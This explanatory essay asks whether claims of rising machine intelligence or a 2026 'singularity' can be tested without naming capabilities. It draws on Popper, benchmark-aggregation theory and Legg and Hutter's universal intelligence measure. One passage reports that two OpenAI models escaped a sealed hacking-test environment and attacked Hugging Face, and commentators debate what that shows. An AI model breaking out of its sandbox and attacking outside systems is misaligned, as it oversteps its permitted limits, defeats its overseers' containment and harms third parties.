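# Can a claim that machine intelligence has increased be tested without naming the capabilities that improved?

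## What do people claim when they say machine intelligence has increased?

People who say that machine intelligence has increased are claiming that computer systems have more of a certain quantity than they used to. Engineers can check a narrower claim, such as that a program now finds flaws in software, because it comes with a task the program could fail. The broad claim usually comes without such a task. Its most ambitious version is that a singularity has begun, meaning roughly that machines have started to improve themselves faster than people can follow. In 2026, the heads of several large AI companies publicly made that claim or one close to it.

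On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Three days earlier Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* describes Musk as endorsing Altman's framing, although the post it reproduces is dated before the interview's release.

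Sam Altman offered very little evidence for his claim that humanity is already in the singularity, though nobody had asked him for any. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he was asked what drives the heads of technology companies and how their work differs from ten years ago. He replied that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about the singularity over lunch, not very seriously, and now they were living in it. He added that AI had advanced along an exponential curve, with no single identifiable tipping point. In the remarks quoted there and in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he does not mention any task that AI can now do but previously could not.

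Musk cited events as evidence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including a break-in that OpenAI had just disclosed. During an internal test of hacking skill, two OpenAI models had escaped their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* adds previously unsolved mathematics problems to Musk's evidence. By early August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he was writing that AI "is already superhuman at many things". In January, Fortune (2026) had quoted him on "the very early stages of the singularity", a claim he made on less evidence. He was responding to Moltbook, a social network where software bots swapped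 tips on automating Android phones and one bot complained about its human.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had used a more cautious image when he closed Google's developer conference in May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the singularity "means the era that we're in". His reasons were that agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) were starting to work, that coding was starting to work properly, and that parts of science and mathematics were moving faster. People could at least check for progress in those fields. But if the word means the present era, we are in or near the singularity regardless of how well agents work. In June, in a conversation hosted by Stanford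 Graduate School of Business (2026), he instead described it as something people would realise ten years from now.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, turns up on lists of people who declared the singularity, Shivam's among them, and he does not belong there. What he declared in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The definition on the table was an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth billions of dollars. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credits that definition to Fridman, while Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits Huang. Either way Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI", and then, when Fridman asked whether he really believed it: "You said billion, and you didn't say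 forever." Talk of the singularity he has dismissed as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

### One word, several claims

The newsrooms that reported Altman's sentence had to interpret it, and they did so differently. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. A machine could outdo people at most work without helping to design its successor, and the reverse is also possible. Experts also disagreed about whether the singularity had arrived. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that it might have, because AI models had solved mathematical problems that people could not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had self-improvement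 in mind and doubted that even Altman believed the claim, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

In the older literature, "the singularity" usually means an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in what AI can do, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems that then contribute more, would cause such an explosion if the loop ran fast enough. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge instead emphasized a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, because humans no longer shape it. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularize the word, expected human-level machines around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045.

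Altman's usage fits none of these very well. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". As Shivam points out, he also called what existed a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He describes a gradual change in which people stay in control and daily life still looks normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez concludes that one could treat each new thing AI learns to do as another sign that the transformation has arrived, and it is hard to think of anything that would count as a sign that it has not.

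People often treat several forecasts as one. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the most capable people at virtually every mental task, and that such systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Evidence for one of these forecasts is not yet evidence for the next. According to Axios, even the self-improvement loop was incomplete in August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing.

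The word "superintelligence" is just as loose. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that later in the year Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number is not based on any scale. Nobody has said what a machine twice as smart as a good lawyer would do with a contract, so it is unclear what a machine 1,000 times smarter would do. ITWeb's opinion article *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that the term "risks collapsing distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased". Similarly, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, argue that people and machines are climbing "no single ladder", because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do.

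### What the critics asked for

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that so far as he knew none of the executives had defined the term, and that nobody except him had bothered to ask. That is mostly fair, though Hassabis had given a reading of the word and Altman had said what his version did not include. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, then tried out definitions himself. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the systems off. If it means merging with machines through brain implants, that plainly hasn't happened. He gave a list of tasks only for Good's sense of the term, a machine far beyond any person at every intellectual activity. The list had ten tasks, taken from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, and Marcus reckoned that current AI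 could do no more than two of them. Readers can dispute that count task by task, which they can't do with his more general verdict that we are not there "no matter how you slice it".

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people would be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight, because from anywhere on an exponential curve the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat. Exponential curves do look the same from every point. If some ability grows as e^(kt), where t is time and k the rate of growth, then moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same factor, since e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt). Rescaling the vertical axis by that factor makes the new graph identical to the old one. No year on the curve is special, so feeling that you are at a turning point is not evidence that you are. The philosopher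 Nick Bostrom made a similar point by comparing a singularity to a black hole, where someone falling in crosses the event horizon without noticing any change.

If Seth is right, Altman and Musk could not have known in July what they said they knew. But Seth still judged that today's systems fall short of a singularity, which he said "has got to be good at everything and change everything". They are strong at coding and mathematical proofs but weak at common-sense reasoning and at doing things in the physical world. So by naming abilities, he can reject a claim of singularity now, even though he can't yet confirm one.

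Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in show how much depends on the missing definition. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman and took the break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models were trying to complete a task people had given them, whereas a singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, saw little more than a badly built sandbox. The three disagreed less about what the models had done than about what a machine would have to do to count as a singularity.

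One proposed test needs no list of abilities. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he would look for AGI in the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. Investors who expect faster growth push that rate up, by his rule of thumb about one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so the 10% growth that some AI executives talk about would go with real rates near 10%. Rates had risen three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributed in part to spending on data centres, and the release of OpenAI's model Astra in September added little. He also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields had fallen on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. These tests measure what investors expect from the economy. Machines could become far more able without growth changing,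 and investors could misjudge both capability and growth.

### A tester's questions from 2007

In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, James Bach (2007) considered the singularity as a software tester. It seemed to him like a project plan that no tester had worked on. He asked what a tester would ask about any product: what features artificial intelligence has, how one would test them, and how one would know they were reliable. He compared a machine that fools people into thinking it is clever to a Ferrari carved out of wax, and argued that a computer's ability to beat you at chess is no evidence that it can help with your taxes. He wrote that he could not take the singularity seriously until he saw "a workable test plan" for it.

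AI researchers now have terms for most of what Bach was asking about. They would call his "feature" a capability, meaning something a system can do to a stated standard on a stated kind of task. The standard matters as much as the task. Halperin asked one of OpenAI's models to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours", so on that occasion the system could do the task with supervision but not unattended.

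Researchers mostly test capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has around 2,500 doctoral-level questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly, and it may not be clear from a single score. A system that scores 80% may solve the same 80% of the tasks every time, or it may solve each task 80% of the time. Anyone who wants to use the system for one particular task needs to know which is true.

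Bach continued the argument in his replies to readers. Chris McMahon suggested another marker, the date when all the world's computers perform as many processing actions as all the world's brains. Bach asked why that would matter, since a billion old Atari consoles plugged in at once are no richer than one. When a reader imagined running a simulated brain at double speed, Bach replied that no one could claim to have a working copy of a human brain without testing it, and that the testing would need something like a specification of the human mind, which nobody has. Another reader, Steve Sandvik, made the same point as Seth nineteen years earlier. He said that the bend in an exponential graph depends only on the scales chosen, and that people in the Dark Ages were at the bend too.

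In the essay, Bach also asked what he called the most important question: how would anyone know that human intelligence doesn't have "secret and subtle features" that nobody has yet identified? This is sound advice for people who draw up lists of abilities, because we use plenty of abilities without noticing them. But it can't work as a condition that a test has to meet, because a doubter could raise the question again after every success.

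Bach also predicted that a "Complexity Barrier" would defeat the singularity, but his demand for a test plan doesn't depend on this prediction. He argued that the more complex a technology is, the more prone it is to break down, until the energy and resources needed to go further approach infinity. In his view, a program capable of taking over from humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, without end. This prediction is the weaker half of the essay. Checking work often takes less skill than producing it, so the endless chain of debuggers may never get started. Bach also gave no date for the barrier and no measure of complexity, which makes it about as hard to test as the singularity. In the comments he softened his position and hoped for "a gradual sort of Singularity" in which small reliability problems slow progress and give people time to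 adjust.

His testing demand, without the prediction, has two requirements. Anyone who says that machine intelligence has increased should name a capability set, meaning the capabilities that the claim depends on, and there should be some way to notice when a capability in that set fails. Altman's remarks in July met neither requirement. Musk and Hassabis named fields, such as hacking, coding and mathematics, but no standard in those fields that a system could fail to meet. Huang came closest, in March, because people can look for a company worth billions that an AI started and runs. Until someone finds one, the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg, "it's a hypothetical". Huang declared again in September that AGI had arrived, citing Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, but he did not mention such a company.

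## Can the claim be proved wrong if no capability is named?

The claim as people usually put it cannot be proved wrong, because "this system is more intelligent than that one" has at least four readings, and a result that refutes one can leave the others unrefuted. The speaker may mean that the system is better at something, that it is better at everything, that its results give a higher total when weighted and added, or that a hidden ability behind all the results has grown. Two invented systems, scored out of 100 on four capabilities, show how much these readings differ.

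| | Mathematics | Coding | Planning | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| System B | 95 | 80 | 45 | 40 |

### Better at something

If "more intelligent" means "better at something", one test result showing that B is better than A at mathematics is enough to confirm that B is more intelligent. But A is better than B at planning, so A is also more intelligent than B. By the same definition, a pocket calculator is more intelligent than its owner because it is better at arithmetic. People use "more intelligent" to rank things, which this definition doesn't allow.

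It is also nearly impossible to refute. Suppose B had lost to A on all four tests. A supporter of B could still say that there must be some untried fifth task on which B would win. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called a theory falsifiable if at least one possible observation report would contradict it. No such report can contradict a bare claim that something exists, somewhere and at some time. Popper gives an example in a later book, quoted by a reader in the forum thread *Karl Popper* (started by Pelle, 2019). It is the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Popper believed this was false, but no number of failed recitations could refute it, because the right verses may be among those nobody has tried.

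Huang's claim that AI could build a company worth billions has the same form. One such company would confirm it, but years without one would not refute it. The claim could be refuted if it included a date and a place to look. If someone predicts that such a company will be listed on a particular stock exchange by the end of 2027, anyone can check the listings on 1 January 2028 to see whether the prediction failed. Chemists had a similar problem with element 72, hafnium, which they searched for in vain until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties and gave them something definite to look for.

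### Better at everything

Here the claim is that B dominates A, meaning B does at least as well on every capability in the set and better on at least one. A single result can refute this, and the planning result in the example does, since B scores 45 and A scores 50.

Dominance cannot be confirmed if the set of tasks has no limit. As Popper argues in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, however many white swans we have seen, we are not justified in concluding that all swans are white. But one counterexample can refute a universal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", so one working machine would refute it. Similarly, a single task on which A beats B refutes "B is better at everything" and confirms "A is better at something".

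If the claim names a finite list of capabilities, testers can either confirm or refute it. In Pelle's thread, a participant called sime argued that an empirical claim should be open to both confirmation and refutation, and that this requires limiting it to a finite range of cases. Popper did not require this limit, since he wanted scientific laws to hold without limit. But "B is more intelligent" does not need to be a law of nature, and a named set of capabilities provides the limit that sime asked for.

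The second half of the definition, "better on at least one", is needed because a claim of superiority requires at least one win as well as an absence of losses. If two systems always tie, "A beats B on no task" and "B beats A on no task" are both true. Stove (2009), in *Popper on Scientific Statements*, made the general point that two denials of existence contradict each other only when one of them also asserts that something exists.

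Requiring B to outperform A on every conceivable task is too strict, because one such task is to give exactly the answer A would give, and B can at best match A on that. Averaging performance over all possible tasks would not require B to win on each one, but it raises mathematical problems of its own.

### A higher total

With equal weights, B's average is 65 and A's is 60. With weights of 0.1 for mathematics, 0.1 for coding, 0.7 for planning and 0.1 for visual reasoning, A leads 54 to 53, although neither system has changed. If "B is more intelligent" means that B's weighted average is higher, the claim is neither true nor false until someone gives the weights.

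The exact condition is easy to work out. Call the weights m, c, p and v, in the order of the table, and let them add up to 1. B's lead over A is then

5m + 20c − 5p + 0v,

so B is ahead whenever m + 4c is greater than p. If mathematics, coding and visual reasoning share equally whatever planning leaves over, A takes the lead once planning has more than 62.5% of the weight.

The claim about totals differs from "better at something" and from dominance only if the speaker commits to something about the weights. "B leads under some weights" is true whenever B is better at any one capability, because all the weight could go there. "B never trails, whatever the weights" requires B to be no worse than A at any capability, which is dominance.

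That commitment can be fairly loose. Suppose people agree only that each of the four capabilities deserves between 10% and 40% of the total weight. Then m + 4c is at least 0.5 and p is at most 0.4, so B leads whatever the exact weights are. Anyone could have refuted the claim by showing that A leads for some weights in that range.

Testing the remaining interpretation, that a hidden common ability has grown, requires more data than the table holds. Researchers would need scores from many systems on many tests. The scores would confirm the interpretation if they rose and fell together across the systems and B came out higher on what the tests share. If either condition failed, they would refute it. Researchers would first have to decide which tests to include.

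### What counts as a refutation

All this assumes that a bad result can refute a claim, and philosophers have objected to that assumption for as long as Popper's criterion has existed. Popper himself made the main objection, that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy is only apparent. He listed four ways a determined defender might avoid refutation. For B's poor score on planning, these would be roughly to add a special excuse (B had too little time), change a definition (planning was never part of intelligence), question the testers' competence or honesty, or question the reasoning of whoever derived the prediction.

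Some of these excuses are true. Testers sometimes fail to get a system's best performance out of it, and a bad prompt can hide an ability. Popper accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory easier to test. "B had too little time" passes only if the defender adds a prediction that testers can check, such as that B will score 60 with twice as long. Popper also allowed changes to a definition, but he insisted on treating the result as a new theory and examining it afresh. So a defender who drops planning from the list has made a different claim, which may well be true.

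A related objection, the Duhem–Quine thesis, is that no test examines a hypothesis alone. Suppose that B will outscore A if B is better at planning and the test is fair. If B does not outscore A, it follows only that B is not better at planning, the test was unfair, or both. Fairness depends on many things, including the wording of the tasks, the grading and the harness (the software that feeds the tasks to the model). Testers can narrow down the cause by varying these one at a time, though they can never vary all of them.

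One bad result is also not enough to refute the claim. Popper counted a theory as refuted only when researchers had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. Chance alone could easily produce the five-point gap on planning if each score came from 100 independent questions, because the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. Each score would need about 800 questions for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. Even a reproducible failure counts only against the version tested, and the developer may release another one next month.

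Critics have also thought it perverse to exclude existence claims from science, since scientists make them so often. Popper answered with the claim that there are verses that summon the Devil. Anyone who counts that claim as empirical has to admit that no observation gives a reason to reject it.

These objections seriously weaken falsifiability as a boundary between science and everything else. Popper conceded that a theory's logical form alone doesn't show which side it belongs on, because so much depends on how its supporters treat it. The objections matter much less for the modest use of falsifiability here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Popper's practical advice that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He also compared accepting a test result to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn. Someone who claims that B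 is more intelligent can follow Popper's advice in a sentence or two, by naming the tests and the result that would count against B.

### Tasks as voters

Makers of large benchmarks face the weighting problem when they combine results on dozens of tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the ranking as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. This lets them apply a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

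The theorem covers benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task and ignore the size of the gaps. It assumes at least three models, and it assumes that the tasks could rank them in any pattern whatever. It then asks for an overall ranking that meets three conditions:

- no single task dictates the result;
- if every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models happen to be in the comparison.

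Arrow's proof, carried over to benchmarks, is that no rule can meet all three for every pattern of results. In practice the last condition is usually the one that fails. Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3; three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1; and two tasks rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting every pairwise win, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 each and model 3 has 7. Now add a fourth model, which four of the tasks place between models 2 and 3, three place between models 2 and 3 again, and two place last. The counts become 16, 19 and 9, so model 2 is now clearly ahead of model 1, although no task has changed its mind about the original three. (The paper prints 17 where the count is 16, which does not affect the order.)

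Holding a separate majority vote on each pair would stop the newcomer from affecting the other models' results, but the votes can fail to produce a ranking. On the same nine tasks, model 1 beats model 2 by six to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. These models can't be ranked because each one loses to another.

Arrow's theorem needs at least three candidates, so none of this affects the comparison of A with B. B wins two tests, loses one and ties one, so a majority vote puts it ahead. But if someone splits planning into three tests, on travel, timetables and deliveries, and A wins all three, A leads by three to two. Splitting planning this way has the same effect as giving it three times the weight. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) lists this sensitivity to task selection among the reasons benchmark scores are losing their standing as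 the main way to compare models.

Arrow's theorem does not cover weighted totals either, because they use the scores themselves. Zhang and Hardt study these totals with measurements instead of a proof. They define a benchmark's diversity as how much the order of the models differs from task to task, and its sensitivity as how much the overall ranking can move after changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replace part of a task's answer key with random answers, which pulls all the models' scores on that task closer together but should not change their order on it.

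Scrambling part of a task's answer key has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. In the example, scrambling six-sevenths of the answer keys for mathematics, coding and visual reasoning while leaving planning intact changes the relative weights to 1, 1, 7 and 1, the weights that put A ahead.

Across seven widely used benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse ones were also more sensitive. The correlation was 0.96 when they measured sensitivity by how many pairs of models could swap places, and 0.77 when they used the largest move by any single model. For eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, where the change was adding weaker models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The OpenLLM leaderboard, whose six tasks ranked models very differently, was among the most sensitive. The right pattern of scrambling could reverse 54% of all pairs among its top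 100 models and move one model by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble one another, scrambling could reverse at most 12% of pairs.

These are worst cases. The search for the most damaging pattern could scramble 99% of a task's answers, which few benchmark makers would do. The fitted line also includes two artificial benchmarks, one with a single task repeated 100 times and one with random scores, so the relationship might be weaker among the real benchmarks alone. And a person with good reasons for particular weights need not accept that changing them is irrelevant. Still, we should expect some link of this kind, because weights can change the ranking only when tasks rank the models differently. A broad list of capabilities is the natural choice for anyone interested in general intelligence, but the weights are likely to matter most for such a list.

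Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Beyond Arrow*, they argue that Arrow's assumption about patterns is unreasonable for benchmarks, because results follow regularities and not every pattern occurs. In their version, measures such as accuracy, response time and length of answer take the place of voters. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, they found circular majorities in 51 subjects, and in 44 subjects adding a model reversed the order of two others. But they also identified conditions that rule out circles. One is that the models can be arranged in a single line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or about two-fifths.

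Where the condition holds, a majority vote guarantees only that the ranking is consistent. The ranking still depends on which measures are counted. Brevity could be one of them, and few people would say that a shorter answer makes a model more intelligent.

### Judging without a list

The best reply to this argument is that people often compare intelligence without listing capabilities. They agree that a ten-year-old is more intelligent than a toddler, and a chimpanzee more intelligent than a goldfish, without first deciding how much each capability counts. Likewise, one person can be healthier than another even though no one has decided how much blood pressure counts relative to eyesight.

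The reply is right about cases like these because every sensible set of weights gives the same answer. The ten-year-old does better at almost anything people would put on the list, so nobody has to choose a particular set. The same is true when a current language model is compared with one from 2019. Anyone who says that such models have become more intelligent since then is right on practically any list of mental tasks, but can't yet say by how much.

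Judgments made without a list of capabilities also rely on unstated weights. A homing pigeon can find its way back from places where most people would be lost, yet we don't conclude it is cleverer than us, because we give that kind of navigation very little weight. This works as long as everyone does the same, but when people's weights differ, leaving out the list only hides the disagreement. LMArena, a website that ranks language models from users' votes on pairs of answers, needs no list. But as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* points out, its users want different things, such as conciseness or warmth, and a single ranking can leave a large group without a model they like near the top.

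The reply gets weaker as abilities become more uneven. Suppose two systems' strengths are unrelated, so that either system is equally likely to be ahead on each capability. The chance that one dominates the other is then 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n capabilities, which is one in eight for four capabilities and about one in 500 for ten. People's abilities tend to go together, which is probably a large part of why we can rank people so casually. We would have to measure machines' abilities to find out whether they go together as closely.

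A and B are an intermediate case. If all combinations of weights are equally likely, B leads in 90% of them, so calling B more intelligent is a fair summary for someone with no particular use in mind. It would mislead a haulage company that wants deliveries planned. Comparing machines with people is harder still if today's systems are as uneven as Seth described, because each side then wins by a wide margin on some capabilities. Two people with different weights can then look at the same results and disagree about which is more intelligent without either being wrong.

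## Can one measure cover every possible task?

If a score covered every possible task, nobody would have to choose which capabilities to include. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a score. They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into a formula in which the wide range is every environment that a computer could simulate.

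They define an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment. Chess fits the same scheme if winning brings a reward.

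### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, which they describe by the probability that it takes each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which they describe by the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
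- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and that somebody has to choose.
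- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

Suppose the only environments were chess and two from Legg and Hutter, called Alternate and Slide. In Alternate, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In Slide, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or spend a turn climbing and earn a larger one on the way down. One agent is a chess specialist, and the other is a general learner that has never played chess. The numbers are invented, and real programs for these environments would be much longer.

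| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0 |

The specialist's score is 0.1/8 + 0.2/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.020. The learner's is 0.9/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.131, which is more than six times as high.

Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program can learn simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. They are less sure about people. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wonder whether a person would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

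### Equal weights

The learner wins in this example because Alternate counts 128 times as much as chess. Environments in an infinite set cannot all count equally, since equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Equal weights are possible for a finite set, but then all agents of a certain kind tie.

A search algorithm looks for a good value of an unknown function by checking one point after another. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that after the same number of checks, any measure of success that depends only on the values found has the same average over all possible functions for every search algorithm, including one that searches at random. They assumed a finite set of points and a finite set of possible values, and they counted only checks of new points. The averages are equal because the probability of seeing any given sequence of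 values, summed over all possible functions, is the same for every algorithm.

An example with three boxes in a row shows why. Each box either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), which gives eight arrangements. Two searchers, Neighbour and Contrary, may each open two boxes, and both start with the left box. If it holds a prize, Neighbour opens the middle box next, and if it is empty, Neighbour opens the right box. Contrary does the reverse.

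| Arrangement | Neighbour's prizes | Contrary's prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Neighbour's method is sensible if adjacent boxes tend to match. It wins on 001 and 110 but loses by the same amount on 010 and 101, where adjacent boxes always differ. No cleverer rule would help, because whatever a searcher has found so far, exactly half of the arrangements that fit it have a prize in any given unopened box. The opened boxes therefore give no clue about the rest.

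With unequal weights, Neighbour's lead is the combined weight of 001 and 110 minus the combined weight of 010 and 101. Someone who thinks prizes cluster might count 001 and 110 twice, in which case Neighbour wins 11 to 9. Contrary wins by the same score if someone who thinks prizes are spread out counts 010 and 101 twice instead. Which searcher is better therefore depends on the weights, which come from a belief about which arrangements are likely or important. Equal weights also reflect a belief, that clustering is no more likely than its opposite. Averaging over all possible weightings doesn't help, because every weighting that favours Neighbour has a mirror image that favours Contrary. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a general theorem of this kind.

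Some unequal weights leave the tie in place. If the weight of an arrangement depends only on how many prizes it contains, then 001 counts as much as 010 and 110 as much as 101, so the two searchers still draw. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that if all the functions in a finite set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. They also give the exact conditions for unequal probabilities, and say that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. So a method's advantage comes from its match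 with the problems that count, and Wolpert and Macready's result does not show that all search methods do equally well on real problems.

Critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that it doesn't apply to their measure, because their weights are unequal. They are correct, but any ranking their measure produces therefore depends on the weights.

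### The reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on which reference machine runs the programs. On a second machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits, Alternate 6 bits and Slide 7 bits. The specialist would then score about 0.253 and the learner about 0.019, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change how much a task counts in Legg and Hutter's formula. The usual defence is that the choice hardly matters, because changing machines alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That number is negligible when measuring the complexity of a very long file. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of c bits multiplies or divides a task's weight by 2^c. In the example, no complexity changed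 by more than 8 bits, yet chess came to count 256 times as much.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later Hutter and a colleague worked out how large it could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider any set of weights that gives every environment a positive weight and adds up to no more than 1. (They also discount later rewards and allow a slightly larger class of environments.) Each such set of weights defines what they call a universal mixture, ξ, and Υ_ξ(π) is the score of agent π under it. An agent with the highest possible score under ξ is a version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent. They prove two results about how far a score can move:

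- For any AIXI that is optimal under a mixture ξ, and for every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any agent π that a computer could run, and for every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that Υ_ξ′(π) is greater than the highest possible score under ξ′ minus ε.

The result about AIXI can be proved with an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and a reward of 1 forever to any other agent. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is divided among all environments in their old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

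The result about computable agents rests on a theorem about what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. For any computable agent π, any universal mixture ξ and any positive number ε, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with π and in which π's expected future reward under ξ is greater than ε.

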